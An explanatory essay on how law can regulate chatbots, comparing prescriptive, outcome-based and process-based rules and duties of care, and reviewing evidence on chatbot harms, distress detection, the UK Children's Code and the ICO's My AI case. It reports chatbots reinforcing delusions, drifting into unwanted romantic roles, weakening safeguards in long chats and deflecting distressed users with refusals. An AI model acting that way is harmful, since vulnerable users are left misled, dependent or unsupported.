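# Design codes and duties of care for conversational AI

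## Chatbots, online safety law and two ways to write a rule

A conversational assistant, or chatbot, is an AI system that answers users in open-ended dialogue. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Lawmakers who want to reduce the harm chatbots do can write the law in two broad ways. A design code sets written requirements for how a company must build or configure its service, such as private default settings for children. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to protect others from foreseeable harm, and it leaves the choice of steps largely to the company.

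Both forms are older than chatbots, but legislatures have begun applying them to this technology with new speed, after several deaths that families have linked to chatbot conversations. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, note that Australia, California and New York all introduced enforceable chatbot regulation between August and November 2025. According to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's technology commission, sixteen American states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, and legislators in more than thirty states had introduced almost a hundred bills that year.

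### Assistants and companions

Many of those bills apply only to companion chatbots, so the definition of that term determines which products they cover. A general-purpose assistant is a chatbot that its maker offers for a wide range of tasks, such as searching, drafting, coding or explaining. A companion chatbot is one that its maker designs or markets for a sustained social or emotional relationship with the user. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, gives Replika and Character.AI as examples. Replika's maker offers it to anyone who wants a friend without judgment or drama, and Character.AI lets people talk to characters they can customise.

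Companion chatbots and general-purpose assistants are built in much the same way and differ mostly in how they are configured and advertised. Both generate replies with a large language model, a system trained on huge quantities of text to predict what comes next. Fraser and colleagues explain that developers make a companion by retraining the model and giving it standing instructions, so that it keeps up a single persona, expresses affection and remembers personal details. General-purpose assistants already do some of this. They reply in a conversational tone, many can recall what a user asked before, and the Congressional Research Service observes that many do not steer away from a conversation that turns intimate.

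Users often ignore how a chatbot is advertised. The Congressional Research Service reports Pew Research Center figures showing that about half of American adults used chatbots in 2026, with one in ten using them for emotional support or advice and one in twenty-five for companionship. Pew did not break these uses down by product, but British researchers have. The UK's AI Security Institute found that only 5% of the people who turned to AI for emotional support used a chatbot marketed for companionship. In a 2025 survey of British teenagers, ChatGPT was the favourite "companion", at 78%. JCOTS cites both findings. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), a study of people who use ChatGPT and Replika, describes users who treated Replika, a companion chatbot, as a writing assistant and ChatGPT as a confidant.

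A person's use of a chatbot can also shift from practical to personal without their deciding it should, and a label fixed on the day of sale cannot reflect that shift. JCOTS describes a six-month interview study in which participants often went through "relational drift", where they came to a chatbot with a task and the exchanges gradually became more personal.

JCOTS concludes that there is no meaningful distinction, for policy purposes, between AI companions and other chatbots that people use for companionship, because the risks come from the underlying model and from design features that both share. That is probably right about who is exposed to the risks, but less convincing about how dangerous each product is. In one study the commission cites, of replies to adolescents in a mental health emergency, general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time and companion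 chatbots 22.2% of the time. The purpose a product is built for seems to affect how well it handles a crisis, even though it is a poor guide to which product a person in crisis will be using.

Small differences in wording can greatly change which chatbots a law covers. One bill before Congress, the CHAT Act, would cover software whose "primary purpose" is to simulate emotional interaction, friendship, companionship or therapeutic communication, which would seem to exclude ChatGPT. Another, the GUARD Act, is based on behaviour. It would cover a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction, and one way to meet that test is to engage in exchanges where the user makes emotional disclosures. A general-purpose assistant could meet it in ordinary use. Fraser and colleagues find the same split between two laws already in force. New York exempts tools "primarily designed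 and marketed for" efficiency, research or technical assistance, while California exempts only systems "used only for" such purposes. On their reading, the Californian law appears to cover ChatGPT, but it is unclear whether New York's does.

### What online safety law was built for

Online safety law was developed for platforms where some people post material and others come across it. Its usual tools are moderating the material and checking who can see it. Hatheway's *Online Safety Regulation*, an essay for the group All Tech Is Human, describes the UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 as covering search engines and services that carry one user's posts to another. More than twenty American states require age checks on a website once pornography makes up a substantial share of its content, typically a third. *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025), by New York University researchers in Tech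 Policy Press, points out that a chatbot has no inventory of content before the user types something, so nobody can classify or screen the material in advance or work out whether a third of it is pornographic. The exchange is also private, with no other users to notice or report it, and Fraser and colleagues add that the harm rarely arises from a single utterance. Ofcom, the British regulator, has confirmed that the Online Safety Act applies to generative AI and chatbots, though the Act as passed left a gap for some standalone ones. As of September 2025, Ofcom also conceded that it was still unsettled how the duties translate into workable rules for such products.

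### Three kinds of rule

Suppose a town wants fewer people hurt by delivery vans. It could set a speed limit of 20 miles an hour. This is a prescriptive rule, which specifies the feature, safeguard or action required. The town could instead require every driver to drive safely. This is an outcome-based rule, which specifies the result to be pursued and lets the regulated party choose the means. A driver might slow down, take a quieter route or wait for the fog to lift. The town could also require the delivery company to keep a fleet safety plan that records where its vans have had accidents, what it intends to do about them and whether that worked. This is a process-based rule, which requires a company to assess, document and manage its own risks.

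Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort the three types of rule by the stage of a company's work at which each intervenes. Prescriptive rules, which they call technology-based, intervene when the company acts. Outcome-based rules, which they call performance-based, intervene at the output stage, and process-based rules intervene at the planning stage. All three aim to reduce pedestrian injuries, but an inspector would check vehicle speeds under the first, hospital casualties under the second, and the company's plan under the third.

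The process-based kind is the least familiar, and American meat inspection shows how it works. Federal inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which is a poor way to catch microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry processors to chart each stage of production, identify the hazards, and find the points at which they could control them. The processor sets a limit for each point, decides how often to check it and what to do after a failure, and keeps records. The department does not approve the plan beforehand, but it can read the plan and the records, take its own samples, and find a violation if the plan is inadequate or contaminated meat leaves the plant.

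A chatbot law can take any of these forms. A legislature might require providers to show a crisis helpline when a user mentions suicide, to keep users reasonably safe from encouragement to self-harm, or to assess that risk in writing and update the assessment with every new model.

### Who works out the detail, and when

Lawyers had been arguing about a related choice long before anyone applied it to software. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, defines the two by timing. A rule has its content before anyone acts: the sign reads 20. A standard gets much of its content afterwards, when a court or regulator decides whether this driver, on this street, in this weather, drove safely. (The word "standard" causes trouble here. An emissions limit is a performance standard to Coglianese, but the number is fixed in advance, so in Kaplow's scheme it is a rule.)

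The timing determines who has to work out what level of care makes sense. With a rule, the lawmaker does this once, at some expense. With a standard, everyone subject to the law has to do it when deciding how to act, and the judge does it again when judging what they did. Kaplow concludes that rules typically cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more to interpret and apply.

Suppose a rule costs £2 million to draft and a standard £200,000, and that working out what the law requires in each case costs £10 under the rule and £100 under the standard. The rule saves £90 a case, so it recovers its extra £1.8 million after 20,000 cases. It is worth the extra drafting cost where the same situation comes up constantly, as on a road. If the situation is rare, or if the technology changes so fast that the rule is obsolete after 5,000 cases, the rule does not recover that cost.

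Kaplow's second point is that people are more likely to obey the law when they can easily find out what it requires. A driver can follow a posted speed limit, but one who has to guess what a court will later call safe may drive too fast or too slowly. However, a clear rule can fit unusual circumstances badly. A limit of 20 forbids driving at 25 on an empty road at four in the morning, yet permits 19 past a school in thick fog. Kaplow also distinguishes when the law's content is decided from how detailed it is, which people often confuse. A rule can be simple or complex, and so can the reasoning a court uses to apply a standard.

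Small companies may prefer rules that tell them what to do. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004), which summarises a workshop of American regulators and academics, records the view that some firms would rather follow an instruction than pay to find their own way of meeting a goal. This may be truer of a start-up running a companion app on another company's model than of a large AI laboratory with a safety department.

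Coglianese and Lazer argue that the choice of regulatory instrument depends on two conditions. If government can cheaply measure the harm, or something that tracks it closely, it can set an outcome and let companies choose the method. If the companies resemble one another and their technology is stable, government can find a method that works and prescribe it. When neither condition holds, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong theoretical case for process-based rules, because companies know more about their own risks than the regulator does.

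They warn, though, that the benefit is only potential unless the regulator can get companies to take the public goal seriously in their planning and then carry out the plan. Some laws do not require the second step. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less of them and has a state-authorised planner certify each plan, but does not require the company to follow it.

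Measurement can also fail when it looks easy. In The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), Coglianese recalls that Volkswagen evaded American limits on nitrogen oxide for seven years. His other examples involve no cheating. American regulators once required medicine containers that children could not open, but adults struggled to open them too, and many left the lids off, which increased the risk of poisoning. The regulators had measured whether children could open the containers and overlooked how adults would use them. Hatheway fears a similar effect online, where a platform worried about self-harm material may also restrict discussion of recovery because that seems safest.

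These arguments are theoretical, supported by cases. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead found no systematic study that compared performance standards with other kinds of regulation, after asking the workshop's participants and an international mailing list and searching the academic literature. In 2017, Coglianese still called the supposed superiority of performance standards "largely theoretical, even conjectural". This literature does not show that either flexible duties or firm rules work better in general.

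### A duty of care does not promise a result

The duty of care that Fraser and colleagues propose for companion chatbots would require providers to take "reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm" and to act in users' best interests. As is usual with a duty of care, harm to a user would not by itself mean that the provider had broken the law, though people often assume it would.

Lawyers call this an obligation of conduct, as opposed to an obligation of result. An emissions limit is an obligation of result, because a factory that exceeds it is in breach however hard its engineers tried. The duty to drive safely is an obligation of conduct, so a drunk driver breaches it even if nobody is hurt, and a careful driver does not breach it by hitting a child who runs out from behind a parked van.

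Suppose one chatbot company tests its model for replies that encourage self-harm, fixes the problems it finds, and monitors for failures after release, but a user still dies. Another releases a model without any testing, and no one is harmed, through luck or because it has few users. Only the second company has failed to take reasonable steps. A duty of care is outcome-based in its aim, since it names safety and leaves the means open, but compliance depends on what the provider did given what it knew or should have known. The company's own records are therefore important evidence, and a death by itself is weak evidence of a breach. A person suing for negligence normally has to show that the breach caused harm, whereas a statute can let a regulator act on the breach alone.

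Providers can also comply with prescriptive rules without making users safe. New York requires companion chatbots to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. These reminders may do little for some of the people the law is meant to protect because, as Fraser and colleagues point out, users can become intensely attached to a chatbot even when they know it isn't human.

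### Two ends of a range

Real laws rarely use only one form. The UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, a set of standards for online services that children are likely to use, contains specific instructions about default settings, but its first standard requires companies to treat the "best interests of the child" as a primary consideration. That standard is as open-ended as anything in a duty of care. Engineers can't build to it from the text alone, so someone has to decide what it requires in each case.

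Duties of care, by contrast, tend to become more specific over time. Companies that face an open duty want to know what will satisfy it, so regulators and trade bodies write codes of practice. Coglianese and colleagues note that these codes can become the kind of prescriptive rules that the flexible rule was supposed to replace. A legislature may go further and add a safe harbour, which treats a company as compliant with the broad duty if it follows a specified code. Fraser and colleagues argue that roughly this happened to the British duty, which began as a broad idea and ended as a set of fairly specific rules that protect the companies that comply with them. They want a chatbot duty to stay open enough that following a checklist would never be sufficient. Providers can object that they cannot plan for a liability if nobody will state its limits.

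The workshop's participants saw the pure forms as the ends of a spectrum, with each rule's position depending on how much discretion it leaves. One of their examples concerns plants beside a railway. A rule that vegetation must not "become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility" and a rule that it must stay at least three feet from the track both set a condition and leave the method to the railway, but the second leaves far less to argue about. Even the speed limit is not quite at the far end, since it lets the driver decide how to keep to 20. A law that required a speed limiter in every van would go further. Legislators can also combine forms in one rule. American regulators prescribe a type of crash-absorbing design for passenger trains and also set how much of an impact the cars must absorb in tests.

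Which form of law, or which mixture, suits conversational assistants, whose effects can depend on who is talking to them and for how long? And how could anyone outside the company check whether the provider has complied?

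## Harms that depend on who is talking and for how long

A chatbot can send the same words to two people and harm only one of them. Tips on skipping breakfast, for example, are unremarkable to most adults but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. This is a context-dependent harm, which nobody can identify from a single reply. It depends on who the user is, why they want the answer, how the conversation has gone so far, and how often they come back.

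The deaths that prompted the new laws often involve several of these harms at once. Fraser and colleagues cite cases including 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide after a sustained romantic exchange with a Character.AI companion, and Adam Raine, who died after using ChatGPT extensively while in acute distress. They call such cases "sentinel events", which show how a serious harm could happen but don't establish that chatbots generally cause it. Establishing what chatbots cause requires experiments with comparison groups. Existing experiments measure outcomes such as loneliness and attachment, because deaths are far too rare to show up among a thousand volunteers.

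### The user

Age matters partly because of how the brain develops. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) explains that brain systems that respond to reward mature earlier than those that control impulses and weigh risks. Teenagers can therefore reason well in neutral settings but are more easily swayed by social feedback or an immediate reward. A chatbot that is always available and usually agrees offers a lot of both. The paper cites a British survey in which 35% of children aged 9 to 17 said that chatting with an AI felt like talking to a friend. Among children with special educational needs or a condition requiring professional help, the figure was 50%. This correlation doesn't show whether these children are more susceptible or just have fewer people to talk to.

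*Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviews 35 studies published between 2022 and 2025 and identifies four features that lead children to treat a chatbot as human-like: a human-like persona, help that adapts to the child, supportive companionship, and fantasy characters that don't look human. Children often knew that the chatbot was a machine but still responded to it socially, which the reviewers call "dual consciousness". The review describes how children behave with chatbots but doesn't estimate how many are harmed, and it lists the lack of studies that follow children over time among the most pressing research gaps.

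A user's mental state can change the effect of a reply more than age does. Agreement that encourages a nervous job applicant may entrench a delusion in someone with psychosis. In August 2026 Transluce, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published an evaluation of 77 model variants using 157 simulated users, many of them difficult cases. Automated judges scored more than 50,000 conversations for 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with clinical experts. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the relevant conversations, and the newest models did so in roughly 2% to 36%. Every model was tested with the same simulated users, so the improvement is a real difference between models. No patients took part, so the evaluation does not show how much the improvement helps them.

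### The purpose

A pharmacology student and a person planning suicide can use the same words to ask which medicines are dangerous in overdose. A chatbot can judge who is asking only from those words and anything the user has said before.

The newest models do well when the purpose is obvious. Transluce found almost no instances of them endorsing or facilitating suicide. The remaining failures mostly came when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Models still wrote fiction about suicide when details suggested that the story was about the user, and occasionally helped draft farewell notes to relatives. A hospice patient might want the same letter for good reasons, and a ban would deny them that help.

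The obvious remedy is to give the system more context. OpenAI has built "safety summaries" that carry relevant information forward within and across conversations, and it asked psychiatrists and forensic psychologists when to create one and how long it should influence replies. The summaries probably help distinguish the student from the person at risk, but they also require keeping some record of what people said at their worst moments.

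### The course of the conversation

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could break down in long conversations. The company said it was also working on ways to respond appropriately when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and then opens another. The safeguards probably weaken because a language model predicts its next words from everything that came before, and a hundred messages of shared despair strongly push it towards more despair.

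Even a safeguard that never weakened would be more likely to fail at least once in a longer conversation. Suppose it works for 999 replies in 1,000 and failures are independent. A conversation with 10 replies then has a 1% chance of containing a failure, and one with 200 replies has an 18% chance. A test that checks single replies would not measure this difference.

OpenAI has since reported progress, estimating in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations it had selected because they were likely to go wrong. The company designed the test and defined a good reply itself, but it was right to test reliability in long conversations.

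AI companions can also drift into roles the user didn't ask for. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a classifier had labelled as probably written by teenagers. Some posts described characters that slid into unwanted romantic or sexual roles. This can happen so gradually that no single message looks like the point where it went wrong.

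### Repeated use

Several randomised trials have studied repeated use, and people often misreport the first large one. In that trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to open-ended, personal or non-personal topics.

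In the trial's best-known result, people who spent longer with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to talk, and although the analysis adjusted for their initial loneliness, someone whose month was going badly might both talk more and feel worse. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so the slight average fall in loneliness over the four weeks could, as Fang and colleagues say, be due to holidays or the season.

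The features they did randomise had small effects. People assigned to use voice were a little less lonely and less dependent than those assigned to use text, and people assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could talk about anything. Even these comparisons are imperfect, because the analysis controlled for time spent, which the assigned mode had itself changed, from 4.4 minutes a day for text to 6.2 for the expressive voice.

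Later trials randomised things closer to what a lawmaker might want to control. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user by turning up or down a steering vector, an adjustment to the model's internal activations. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, 1,506 others had a single conversation.

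Relationship-seeking versions left people 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended than versions that avoided a relationship. They were also 11 points more engaging in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. These findings are causal, so they show that a design choice can create attachment. But attachment peaked with moderately relationship-seeking models, so a company that toned down its most effusive persona might end up with one that people find harder to leave.

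A smaller trial points to weaker effects. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that 183 people spent 21 days either chatting daily with an AI companion or playing word games. The trial found no overall difference in loneliness or human relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested the effect of taking chatbots away, a comparison missing from the MIT trial. The researchers blocked 625 regular ChatGPT users from more than thirty AI assistants, for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. The two-week group became less lonely by a tenth of a standard deviation, a small effect, and saw more people in person. Mood and broader wellbeing did not change significantly. The difference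 in loneliness persisted two weeks after access returned, though only 442 people answered that survey. Participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected their answers.

Most of these people (84%) used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Some said afterwards that they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked ChatGPT. If the effect is real, some of the social harm from chatbots comes from good answers to ordinary questions, and restrictions on flirtation, flattery or simulated emotion would not prevent it.

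Evidence over longer periods is correlational. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who stayed heavily engaged had lower wellbeing, and less time with other people in person explained most of the link. But engagement and human contact were measured in the same follow-up survey, so the study cannot show whether the chatbot displaced friends or people with fewer friends turned to the chatbot.

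AI companions also help people. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) describes research in which they relieved loneliness in the moment by making users feel heard. It also describes research in which heavy, dependent use made loneliness worse, especially for people with little human support. The same person can experience both effects at different times. The evidence that companions provide immediate comfort is stronger than the evidence that the comfort lasts.

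Very little of this evidence comes from experiments on teenagers, so the best evidence on them is what they write. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) examines 318 posts about Character.AI by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. Many had started using it for support or creative play, and some went on to describe lost sleep, falling grades, strained relationships, and relapses after trying to quit. The researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "addict" and "obsess", so the posts illustrate what overreliance is like but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

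OpenAI's own figures suggest that long sessions are not typical, at least on ChatGPT. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that fewer than 2% of teenage users talk to it for more than three hours at a stretch. An average of under 15 minutes a day is compatible with a small group of heavy users, who are the people a safety rule is mostly meant to protect.

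### Why detecting distress is harder than it sounds

If harm depends on the user, a natural rule is to require special treatment for users in distress, but these users are hard to find. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. It does not seem to have published a newer estimate.

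OpenAI gave this figure as a share of users, but Fraser and colleagues misreport it as a share of interactions, and heise's *ChatGPT*, a news report, as a share of weekly conversations. OpenAI's figure for messages is 0.05%, which includes both implicit and explicit signs. The distinction matters because the rarer the thing a detector looks for, the larger the share of its alarms that are false.

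Suppose a million people use a chatbot in a week, and 1,500 of them (0.15%) show these signs. A detector flags 90% of those 1,500 people (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity).

| | Show signs of suicidal intent | Do not | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Detector raises an alarm | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Detector stays silent | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

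Only 1,350 of the 11,335 alarms, about 12%, are correct. With 800 million weekly users, the same detector would raise about 9 million alarms a week, about 8 million of them false, and still miss 120,000 people. If it checked individual messages at the 0.05% rate, only about 4% of its alarms would be correct.

At 99.9% specificity, false alarms fall to about 1,000 and 57% of alarms are correct. But the easy way to reach that specificity is to raise the threshold for an alarm, which makes the detector miss more of the people it is meant to find. The 90% sensitivity figure may be optimistic anyway. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, cite a test in which the best available moderation system missed about a third of risky conversations between young people and generative AI.

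A second check on the flagged cases would also help. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, 92% of the cases flagged by both would be correct, but another 135 people per million would be missed. In practice, both checks might make the same mistake, such as flagging a bleak song lyric. Human reviewers could judge more of these cases correctly, but there are few of them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read.

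A rule triggered by "detected distress" needs to match the response to the rate of false alarms. Showing a helpline to about seven people who don't need it for each one who does is a minor nuisance. Telling a parent, calling the police or locking an account at the same error rate is much more serious. A rule that specifies only the response also lets the company set the detection threshold, which determines who gets help. Unless the law sets a standard for detection, a company can reduce its obligations by looking less hard for distress.

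In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that can alert a linked parent to dangerous chats. In October the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that testers had discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts without triggering an alert. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports OpenAI's reply that linking can take hours to take effect, so most of the tests may have finished before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media, the institute's parent organisation, answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations produced alerts.

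OpenAI may be right about the delay, but a high threshold, set to spare parents many false alarms, would also explain why alerts come only after weeks of evidence. Either way, a parent who takes a lack of alerts as reassurance is worse off than one who never had the feature.

### When the safeguard does the harm

Refusals can hurt the people they are meant to protect. Someone who mentions suicidal thoughts because they want to talk about them may get a phone number and a change of subject. Namvarpour and colleagues note that teenagers turn to chatbots partly because counselling has long waiting lists, so for some of them an imperfect conversation with a chatbot is realistically the only one available. When Neugnot-Cerioli asked AI companies what they found hardest, their answers included deciding when a chatbot should refuse or deflect. Clinicians don't fully agree either, and those who rated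 ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

Researchers know little about how often refusals do damage, because few have checked whether safeguards of any kind work. Saha and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI and found that remedies for most of the risks had only been proposed. Developers had built few of these remedies and tested fewer, and the tests often measured technical performance. Such a test might show that a filter blocks 95% of the messages on a list, but not whether children are safer.

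Taking a companion away can also cause distress. Character.AI began restricting open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025. In the larger set of Reddit posts, Namvarpour and colleagues found users who felt grief or guilt over a companion even though they knew it was artificial, and who were upset by outages and changes to the model. The randomised trial by Kirk and colleagues is consistent with this, as sadness at parting rose most in the final week, when people were about to lose access.

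Yet some teenagers in the Character.AI study said that restrictive changes to the platform had helped them stop, and the people who gave up AI for two weeks in Zhao's trial felt less lonely. Zhao's participants had volunteered, were paid $40 a week and knew they would get ChatGPT back, and few had treated it as a companion. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) suggests that the effects of a disruption probably vary with the relationship and how the company handles the change. A provider that has to withdraw a companion for safety reasons can still give notice, let users keep their conversation histories and help them find support elsewhere.

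## Age-appropriate design codes

The UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, or Children's Code, came into force in September 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, wrote the code. The code therefore governs what companies do with children's information, and it can help with chatbot harms only when they involve that information.

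In section 123 of the Data Protection Act 2018, Parliament ordered the ICO to write the code. Baroness Kidron led the preceding debate, according to the ICO's *Background to the Children's Code*. The ICO's *Age appropriate design* explains that the code sets out how existing law, chiefly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to children. The code created no new offence. Under section 127, the Commissioner must take the code into account when judging whether a service has met its data protection duties, and courts must do the same where it is relevant. Following the code is good evidence of compliance, though not a safe harbour, and a company that ignores it will find it harder to show that it treats children's data fairly. Serious breaches of the underlying law carry fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

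The code applies to online services "likely to be accessed by children", meaning anyone under 18, even if the company didn't intend children to use them. The ICO takes "likely" to mean more probable than not. It considers how much a service appeals to children and what the company does to keep them out. An existing service is covered once children form a substantive and identifiable group of its users. A general-purpose assistant popular with teenagers would almost certainly meet that test. An adults-only companion app can stay outside the code if it actually keeps children out.

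There is an odd gap for therapy. Section 123 excludes "preventive or counselling services", so a chatbot that specifically offers counselling to teenagers could fall outside the code, while one that offers them friendship falls inside. Teenagers might tell both the same things. (The GDPR would still apply to each.)

### Fifteen standards of three kinds

Several of the code's fifteen standards ban or prescribe specific practices. Under one, companies are to switch location tracking off by default, and under another they are not to use nudge techniques for certain purposes. Yet Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner who issued the code, wrote in its foreword that the standards "do not ban or specifically prescribe". The table sorts all fifteen by the kind of rule each most resembles.

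| Kind of rule | Standards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive (mostly fixed settings) | Default settings, data sharing, geolocation, parental controls, profiling, nudge techniques | Show the child an obvious sign when a parent is monitoring them |
| Outcome-based (open standards) | Best interests of the child, age-appropriate application, transparency, detrimental use of data, data minimisation, connected toys, online tools | Make the child's best interests a primary consideration in design |
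| Process-based (documentation and follow-through) | Data protection impact assessments, policies and community standards | Assess the risks to children in writing and reduce them |

Some of these classifications are debatable. The standard on policies is process-based in that the company writes the rules and must then uphold them. The Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals does not require that second step.

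Four of the six prescriptive standards (default settings, data sharing, geolocation and profiling) let a company depart from the rule if it can demonstrate a compelling reason, taking account of the child's best interests. An engineer can build the default directly from the text, but a company that wants a different setting has to justify it with an argument about child welfare.

### A chatbot that remembers

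Suppose a 14-year-old talks to a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations, plays an affectionate character and ends most of its replies with a question. The ICO assesses companies against the headline wording of the fifteen standards, three of which are most relevant to this chatbot.

The standard on default settings requires "high privacy" unless the company can justify something else. Long-term memory would probably have to be off by default, at least where the chatbot works without it. The data minimisation standard supports this too, because it requires separate choices over each element of the service that a child might activate. But the company may have a good reason to leave memory on, such as carrying a mention of suicide from one conversation to the next, as OpenAI's safety summaries do. The code doesn't settle whether that reason is sufficient, but it requires the company to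 justify its choice. The default settings standard doesn't affect the chatbot's affectionate character, because that isn't a privacy setting.

The standard on nudge techniques forbids companies from using them to get children to provide unnecessary personal data or weaken their privacy protections. A homework helper that keeps asking which school a child attends would probably breach it. A chatbot that asks "What happened next?" after a girl describes a fight with her mother is much harder to classify. The question draws out personal data, but a good listener would ask it too, and almost any disclosure can be called necessary when the whole service is conversation. A character that begs her not to log off may not be designed to collect data, and if it isn't, the standard's headline wording doesn't cover it.

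The standard on detrimental use of data might cover a chatbot that tells a girl "You told me nobody else listens to you", since it uses what she said earlier to keep her talking. However, the standard covers uses that "have been shown to be detrimental" to children's wellbeing, and the randomised trials of chatbots have mostly recruited adults and found small effects. A regulator would struggle to prove that memory or a persona harms children in general. It could establish a breach more quickly under another part of the standard, which covers uses of data that go against industry codes, other regulations or government advice. If ministers advised against companions that discourage children from leaving, a company that used children's data to discourage them would be in breach even without evidence from a randomised trial.

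The code's largest gap is the content and tone of replies. A chatbot can flatter, flirt, or explain how to hide weight loss without using a stored profile. A lawyer could argue that a child's message is itself personal data, that generating a reply processes it, and that a harmful reply is therefore unfair processing. The best-interests standard gives this argument some support. But the code gets its legal force from data protection law, so the regulator would have to reframe a complaint about what a chatbot wrote as one about how the company handled data.

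### The My AI investigation

The ICO's investigation of My AI, the chatbot inside the messaging app Snapchat, shows how data protection law applies to a real product. Snapchat had 21 million monthly users in the UK in May 2023, according to the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023). Its owner, Snap, released My AI to paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and to all British users on 19 April. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) reports that, in the weeks when only subscribers had access, 13- to 17-year-olds made up about a quarter of the subscribers active on an average day but more than a third of the people using My AI.

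The decision also describes how the chatbot worked. Snap sent each query to OpenAI along with earlier queries, Snap's own instructions, whether the user was a teenager and, if they had shared their location, their city. OpenAI's model wrote the reply, which Snap then checked against a list of terms. When a query suggested that the user might want to buy something, Snap passed it to Microsoft, which supplied an advertisement. Users could give My AI a name and a personality. Snap also kept summaries of past conversations, called "Memories", so that the chatbot could use facts about users later.

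The GDPR requires a company to write a data protection impact assessment before it starts processing data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. The assessment describes the processing, its risks and the measures against them. Snap dated its first assessment 24 February, three days before the launch. When the ICO informally asked to see the assessment, Snap declined, calling it a "live document" that it was still updating. The ICO used its formal powers on 19 May and had four unredacted versions by 5 June. It opened its investigation on 23 June.

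On 6 October 2023 the Commissioner issued a preliminary enforcement notice against Snap. He alleged that Snap had not systematically described its data processing or considered whether that processing was necessary and proportionate now that it involved generative AI. He also alleged that Snap had not properly assessed the risks of marketing to teenagers, of handling sensitive information such as health details on a large scale, and of users not understanding what happened to their data. He said it had not identified adequate measures against those risks either. He thought Snap should have consulted him before launch, because all four versions of its assessment recorded a high remaining risk to 13- to 17-year-olds. He proposed to order Snap to stop processing British users' data for My AI until he had approved a new assessment.

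Snap sent written arguments on 3 November and a fifth assessment on 22 November, and put its case at a hearing in December. In the new assessment, Snap broke down the processing in much more detail, considered how generative AI changed the amount of sensitive data people shared, examined the risks to teenagers specifically, and explained how far each safeguard would reduce them. Snap said it had recorded the high risk in the earlier versions by mistake, and the Commissioner accepted a signed witness statement to that effect. On 21 May 2024, the Commissioner decided that the fifth assessment complied with the law and that he had no grounds for an enforcement notice. The ICO (2024) announced the closure and said the case should be a "warning shot for industry".

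The threat of an order led Snap to do the analysis the law required, but by then My AI had been running for almost nine months and had been available to every British user for seven of them. The Commissioner limited his decision to the assessment and the duty to consult. He found the assessment adequate without sampling My AI's replies, and made no finding on whether those replies were good for teenagers or on the rest of Snap's processing.

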